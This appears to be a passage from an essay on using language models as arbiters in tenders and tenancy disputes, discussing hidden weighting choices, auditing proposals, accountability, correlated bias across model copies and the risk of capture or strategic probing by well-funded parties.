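When a government scores bids from two firms, the calculation treats both alike, but the weights given to price and other criteria can decide who wins. Data cannot show how much a government should care about price. In an ordinary tender, officials can publish the weights and voters can object to them. A language model can recommend a firm without anyone having written down any weights, and its recommendation may still look like a finding of fact.

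Auditing can bring some of these choices into the open. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) notes that American federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", and proposes three rules for such systems. Agencies would keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions. If changing a model amounted to changing the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through a new official procedure. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard of quality, fairness and accuracy.

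The second rule would help with the problem of permanence, because a government could not quietly replace the arbiter between cases. The third rule brings back the regress of guardians. If judges defer to the audit, whoever writes the standard and appoints the auditors gains much of the power to make the final decision, and a party to the disputes has a reason to influence whoever holds that power.

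An audit also does not make anyone answerable for a bad decision. Leibo and colleagues point out that people accept human judges partly because they can appeal judgments and hold judges responsible for misconduct. For AI systems with no identifiable owner, they suggest borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court could likewise seize an AI system's funds or stop its software. Seizing the funds might compensate the loser, but stopping the software would interrupt every other case the system was hearing.

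### One arbiter, very many cases

The comparison with a head of state fails most clearly on the number of cases. Pedro II dissolved the Brazilian chamber eleven times in a reign of nearly fifty years, while a single model could hear more disputes than that in a minute. Finke and Casper observe that people have many different biases, but every copy of a model has the same ones. If a model wrongly favoured landlords in 2 per cent of 100,000 cases, 2,000 tenants would lose cases they should have won. Human judges might make as many mistakes, but some would favour landlords and others tenants.

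The same scale makes the arbiter more valuable to capture. A landlords' association that wanted friendlier judges would have to influence many people, whereas a small change to one widely used model could affect every case at once. A large company might also gain an advantage without changing the model, by running thousands of invented disputes through it to learn which arguments win, something an ordinary tenant could not afford to do.

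Scale also allows a direct test of neutral procedure. A tester can give a model the same file a thousand times and swap the names, whereas no one could make Hindenburg hear Schleicher's request for a dissolution again as if it had come from Hitler. Finke and Casper's results show the value of such experiments, because the partiality they found was too slight to notice in ordinary use. Swapping names will not reveal every bias, however. A model that gives too much weight to written contracts will favour whichever side usually drafts them, whatever its name is.

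A head of state also deals with politicians and officials who have their own advisers. In the German scenario, the landlord and the tenant each took advice from an AI system before a third system mediated. If all three used the same model, an error in its reading of tenancy law could mislead both parties and reappear in the proposed settlement, and nobody involved would be likely to notice.
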